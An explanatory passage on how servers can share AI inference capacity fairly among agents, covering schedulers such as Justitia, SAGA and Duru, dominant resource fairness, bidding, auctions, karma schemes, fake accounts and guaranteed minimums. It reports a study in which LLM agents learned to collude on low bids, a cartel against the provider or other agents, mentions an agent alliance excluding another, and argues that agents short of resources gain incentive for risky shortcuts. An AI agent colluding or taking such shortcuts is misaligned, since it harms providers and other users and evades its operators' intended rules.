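*Justitia* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that estimates the order in which agents would finish under equal sharing, then serves them in that order and lets each use as much of the server as it can. When two agents were merging documents on one GPU, the average completion time fell from 210 seconds to 166, and neither agent finished later. With a wider mix of agents, the average was 57.5% lower than with the Virtual Token Counter. About 8% of agents took longer, by less than 10% on average.

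Justitia has to predict each task's size, which it does with a small neural network for each type of agent. An owner could probably exploit the rule by splitting a large job among several small agents, since each would come early in the order.

*SAGA* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) takes deadlines into account. A customer's priority is the sum, over all its tasks, of

$$\frac{\text{work remaining}}{\text{time until the deadline}}$$

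In a test with ten simulated customers, the three lightest users met 98.7% of their deadlines under SAGA, compared with 43.2% on a standard server that took requests in order of arrival. The heaviest users' rate also rose, from 89.4% to 99.1%. The tradeoff was lower output. In a separate test, SAGA completed 8.7 tasks a minute, compared with 12.4 for a strategy designed for volume. SAGA's theoretical guarantee assumes that total demand doesn't exceed capacity, so it doesn't cover a severe shortage.

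If customers set their own deadlines, a customer can double its priority by claiming to have half as much time. *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* (2026) lists similar tactics, such as overstating a request's importance, splitting up workloads, and writing prompts that cause a lot of hidden computation.

Lee and colleagues' scheduler, Duru, gives each agent a score. It estimates how long the agent's model calls would have taken on an otherwise empty server, compares this with how long they took, and adjusts for how busy the server is. An agent with a score of 1 has received an equal share, and one with a higher score has fallen behind. Duru serves the agents with the highest scores first, without relying on forecasts or declared deadlines.

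A rule adopted for efficiency can also widen the gap in these scores. Servers often keep an agent's context in memory while the agent waits for a tool, which avoids recomputing the context but makes other agents wait for space. In a test with 100 coding agents, this practice improved the median score from 1.4 to 1.0 but worsened the 99th-percentile score from 6.6 to 10.7.

Duru reduced this worst-case score by an average of 44.4% across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, though it made the score worse in one. Its output ranged from 92% to 127% of the comparison system's. The tests ran on real GPUs with recorded traffic from coding agents.

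Adding hardware alone didn't solve the problem. In simulations that kept the number of agents per GPU constant, the worst delays could grow as the system expanded from 8 GPUs to 256. Agents tend to stay on the machine that stores their context, and a larger system is more likely to have an overloaded machine. Better sharing can replace some hardware. In a simulated replay of 48 hours of traffic, 97.4% of tasks under Duru took no more than five times as long as they would have taken alone, and Duru used 76 GPUs on average. Under NVIDIA's Dynamo software, the figure was 93.4%, with 89 GPUs.

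Duru gives one share to an agent and its helpers together, so an agent doesn't get a larger share by starting more helpers. But a principal who starts ten separate agents still gets ten shares.

### Dividing several resources at once

Agents may need computing time, tool calls and memory in different proportions. In *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed identifying the resource each agent needs most, relative to the total supply, and equalising the agents' shares of those resources.

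Suppose there are 9 units of computing time and 18 tool calls. Each of agent A's tasks takes 1 unit of computing time and 4 tool calls, and each of agent B's takes 3 units and 1 call. One task uses 2/9 of all the tool calls for A and 1/3 of all the computing time for B, so these are their dominant resources. If A runs *a* tasks and B runs *b*, equal dominant shares require

$$\frac{2a}{9} = \frac{b}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = 1.5b$$

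Computing time runs out when *a* + 3*b* = 9, which gives *b* = 2 and *a* = 3.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Computing time | Tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 3 of 9 | 12 of 18 |
| B | 2 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 18 |

Each agent holds two-thirds of the resource it needs most, and four tool calls are left over. Neither agent would gain by swapping shares, because A could complete only half a task with B's share and B only one task with A's. If the operator had split both resources equally, A could have run only 2.25 tasks and B only 1.5.

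Exaggerating doesn't help A in this example either. If A claims to need six tool calls per task, the rule gives it 13.5 calls but only 2.25 units of computing time, so it completes 2.25 tasks instead of 3. Ghodsi and colleagues showed that, in general, agents do best by reporting their needs truthfully. But Metin (2025), in *Precomputed Dominant Resource Fairness*, reports a strategy that lets users get more by inflating their demands. The original model also assumes that each agent needs resources in fixed proportions, whereas an AI agent can often search less and reason more, or the reverse.

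People can also disagree about what the rule should count. *No justified complaints* (2011) focuses on bottlenecks, the resources that run out. In the example, the bottleneck is computing time, and B has twice as much of it as A. Demands also change over time, and *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (2021) analyses a version in which no user would prefer another's running total. This comes closer to testing for lasting rank than equality at a single moment does.

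### Bidding for a share

Under proportional bidding, also called the Kelly mechanism, an agent's share is its bid divided by all the bids. If agent *i* bids $x_i$ and the capacity is *C*, it receives

$$d_i = \frac{x_i}{\sum_j x_j}\,C$$

Everyone pays the same price per unit, and anyone who bids gets some capacity. But shares are proportional to bids, so a principal who bids nine times as much as another gets nine times the capacity. If bidders ignore their own effect on the price, capacity goes where it has the highest value in money. Large bidders have a reason to bid less to keep the price down, but even then the total value is at least three-quarters of the maximum.

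In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents based on Google's Gemini Pro played this game. In the simplest version, two agents each valued the whole resource at 2. At equilibrium, both bid 0.5, and each gets half the resource and a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still gets half but makes a profit of 0.9. Either agent could then make 1.2 by raising its bid to about 0.35, so this agreement is fragile.

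Agents that were told to consider only the current round moved to the equilibrium. In another version, agents were told that everyone would save money by lowering their bids together, and were advised to match low bids and punish high ones. Over three trials of ten rounds each, these agents learned to keep their bids low. In larger groups, they did this only if they could see each other's bids. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically.

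The instructions nearly spelled out the strategy, so the experiment is weak evidence that agents would form such a cartel on their own. It does suggest that a provider selling capacity this way could guard against collusion by publishing only the total of the bids. When there are only two agents and they value the capacity equally, a cartel only takes money from the provider, but in a larger group, a few agents could in principle collude in a similar way against the rest.

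*Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auction for places in a server's queue. The server groups requests, much as a frequent batch auction groups orders on a stock exchange, and customers bid for an earlier place within the group. Suppose three requests would gain $8, $4 and $2 from going first instead of last, and half as much from going second. The server puts them in that order, and each customer pays the amount the others lose because of its bid. The $8 bid reduces the other two customers' gains from $4 and $1 to $2 and nothing, so the first customer pays $3. The second pays $1 and the third pays nothing.

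These payments make it best for each customer to bid its true value in a single auction, if customers don't collude. Preventing collusion is still an open problem. A customer with a limited budget that bids in many auctions has to spread its money across them. When automatic bidders did this independently in a simulation, total value fell by about 10%.

### Equal budgets and favours that carry over

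An auction favours the rich because bids reflect the principal's wealth as well as the task's urgency. In the conceptual paper *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) propose correcting this by giving everyone's agents the same starting budget in a special currency. A charity with one urgent job could then spend all 100 of its credits on it and outbid a firm that has to spread its 100 credits over 20 jobs.

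Equal credit budgets stay equal only if agents can't trade credits for money. If a charity can sell its credits, a richer firm can buy them and outbid it, although the charity gets paid. Equal budgets also don't make agents equally good at bidding. In Anthropic's Project Deal, everyone had the same $100, and people with the stronger model still got better prices.

A karma scheme replaces the budget with a record of past favours. Agents earn points by letting others go first and use them to go first themselves. Suppose A and B compete for one fast slot each working day, and waiting carries a penalty of 10 if an agent's job is urgent and 1 if it isn't. A has an urgent job on Monday and B has one on Thursday. If a coin toss decides who gets the slot each day, their combined penalty averages 14 a week. If A gives B a point to go first on Monday and B gives it back to go first on Thursday, the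 total is 5. Neither agent needs money, and exchanging points stops one agent from always going first, much as redistribution limits concentration in models of wealth exchange.

Karma therefore lets agents save up credit, which the Virtual Token Counter prevents. This can cause the problem that Sheng and colleagues wanted to avoid, where an agent that has been yielding for months could suddenly take over the server. A cap or an expiry date on points would prevent this. Agents could also join queues for slots they don't want, to earn points by giving them up.

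A more basic difficulty is that karma measures an agent's urgency relative to its own ordinary days. A hospital's agent with urgent work every day never has a good moment to yield, so it can't earn the points it needs. Since most agents exist only briefly, the points would also have to belong to the principal's account.

### One owner with many accounts

Equal shares have a common weakness. Suppose a server divides its capacity equally among *n* accounts, and one owner opens *k* accounts instead of one. There are now *n* − 1 other accounts and *k* of the owner's, so the owner gets

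$$\frac{k}{n+k-1}$$

| Accounts the owner opens | Owner's share | Share of each of the nine others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 9% |
| 5 | 36% | 7% |
| 10 | 53% | 5% |
| 91 | 91% | 1% |

Registering extra accounts gets an agent more service under the Virtual Token Counter when the server is overloaded, because each account has its own count. It also works under dominant resource fairness. If agent A in the earlier example registers twice, it completes about 4.2 tasks instead of 3, and B completes 1.4 instead of 2. With equal budgets, every new account brings another 100 credits, and a karma scheme that gives newcomers free points has the same problem. If newcomers start with no points, honest newcomers start with the lowest priority.

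Proportional bidding resists fake accounts best, because $6 buys the same share whether it comes from one account or three. But it also gives the most to whoever has the most money.

Charging a fee for each account is a poor defence against owners who open extra ones, because a fee high enough to deter them can take most of the benefit from honest users. Suppose ten owners have one account each and capacity worth $1,000 a day is split equally among accounts, so that an honest share is worth $100. A second account would bring its owner another $82 a day, so only a daily fee of at least $82 would deter it. If everyone has to pay that fee, honest users lose 82% of the benefit of their share. With *n* owners, the fee has to be at least (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of an honest share, which is 98% when there are 100 owners. The operator would do better to make the first account cheap and later ones expensive,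 but to do that it must know which accounts have the same owner.

Pattison and colleagues argue that agents should identify themselves and the principals who authorized them. Where a person could use a service anonymously, they suggest that the agent prove only that someone has authorized it. This protects privacy, but the service can't enforce a limit per principal with that proof alone, because ten agents with ten anonymous authorizations could all belong to one person. The service would also need to recognize the same principal each time, for instance by a fixed pseudonym.

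Verified identity also excludes people who lack the right documents, and it creates records of what everyone's agents do. People can also rent out their identities. In the example above, a person who doesn't use their share could charge a heavy user $40 a day for it, and both would gain. Companies can register subsidiaries, which makes it harder to decide what counts as one owner.

A limit per principal can also be unfair when everyone is honest. A company that rents out agents to 5,000 customers would have the same limit as a hobbyist. If the service counts the customers separately, it has to trust the company's customer list or verify each one.

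Pattison and colleagues propose that agents should be restricted only when the restriction helps to prevent a concrete harm, no milder measure is enough, and the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits. Identity checks might well meet these conditions for a handful of scarce hospital appointments, but probably not for reading a public timetable.

### Arguments against equalising

If an unfinished task is worthless, giving agents equal shares at every moment can waste the whole supply. Suppose ten agents each need 20 units to finish and there are only 100. An equal split gives each agent ten units, and nobody finishes. A lottery that gives 20 units to each of five agents is better because those five can finish, and it still treats all ten equally by giving each the same chance of winning.

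A second objection is that urgent work should go first. In a test on a real server, Harris and colleagues' auction increased the total value to customers by 12% to 18.6% compared with an order that ignored bids. The gain reached 100% when customers whose requests overlapped also had similar values. The average wait hardly changed, so the gain came from which requests went first. However, the researchers invented the customers' values and assumed that everyone bid truthfully. They also defined value as willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as urgency. Equal budgets and karma can capture much of the benefit of serving urgent work first without relying on wealth, as long as few principals have urgent work all the time.

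Prices can also attract new capacity. If customers pay a lot for fast service during a shortage, providers have a reason to buy more machines, and everyone may benefit later. A rule that makes everyone queue equally weakens this incentive because prices no longer reflect the shortage. But a new data centre takes a long time to build, and until it opens, paid priority only changes who waits.

A provider that maximizes profit may also exclude customers who would pay more than it costs to serve them. Suppose a firm would pay $10 for a service, a student would pay $4, and each costs $1 to serve. At a price of $4, the provider sells to both and earns $6. At $10, it sells only to the firm and earns $9, so it chooses the higher price and excludes the student. Adding a slow, cheap tier could let it serve the student too, but only if that tier is slow enough that the firm doesn't choose it. *Pricing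 Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) finds the same pattern in a more general model of prices for model speed, in which the most profitable menu excludes all buyers below a certain value.

The strongest objection to equalising access may be that people would still get unequal results. Two principals with the same token allowance can get very different results if one has a better model, cleaner data or a skilled engineer who arranges the cache well. People without an agent gain nothing from equal treatment of agents. An operator can equalise only what it controls, which is a reason to judge its rules both by the Gini coefficient of tokens and by whether people's tasks get done.

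### A guaranteed minimum with paid priority above it

An operator can combine equal shares with prices by reserving part of its capacity for a basic allowance that every principal gets and selling the rest. Pattison and colleagues mention such baseline services among the remedies others have proposed for unequal agents, though they don't expect an easy solution.

Suppose ten principals share 100 units, and one of them makes 90% of the bids by value. Each has a task that needs four units, and the rich one also has plenty of other work.

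| Rule | Rich principal | Each of the others | Others who finish | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proportional bidding for everything | 90 units | 1.1 units | None | 0.80 |
| 40 units reserved, 60 sold | 58 units | 4.7 units | All nine | 0.48 |
| Equal shares | 10 units | 10 units | All nine | 0 |

With the reserve, shares are still very unequal, but all nine poorer principals can finish their tasks. The rich principal keeps most of its extra capacity and can still pay for urgent work. If some principals don't use their allowance, the operator can pass it to others, as under max-min fairness, so no machine sits idle.

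A reserve also limits how much an owner can gain from fake accounts. An owner with ten accounts would get about 21 units of the reserve, compared with 53 units if the operator divided everything equally. But each honest principal's allowance would drop from 4 units to 2.1, which is too little to finish the task, so even a modest guarantee needs some check on identity.

Letting agents pay for priority above the minimum won't necessarily help those at the bottom. In the three-agent GPU game described earlier, an $80 fee for favours broke up the alliance but left the excluded agent with nothing. Today's providers offer guarantees mainly at the top of the market, through reserved capacity and long contracts, while ordinary customers have limits on their use but no guaranteed minimum.

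The size of the minimum matters as much as its existence. In the example, a reserve of 30 units would give each poorer principal about 3.8 units in total, too little for any of them to finish. By the threshold argument, an agent that falls just short of what it needs has the most to gain from a risky shortcut. A minimum that is slightly too small could therefore give agents a stronger reason to take such a shortcut than a much smaller one would.
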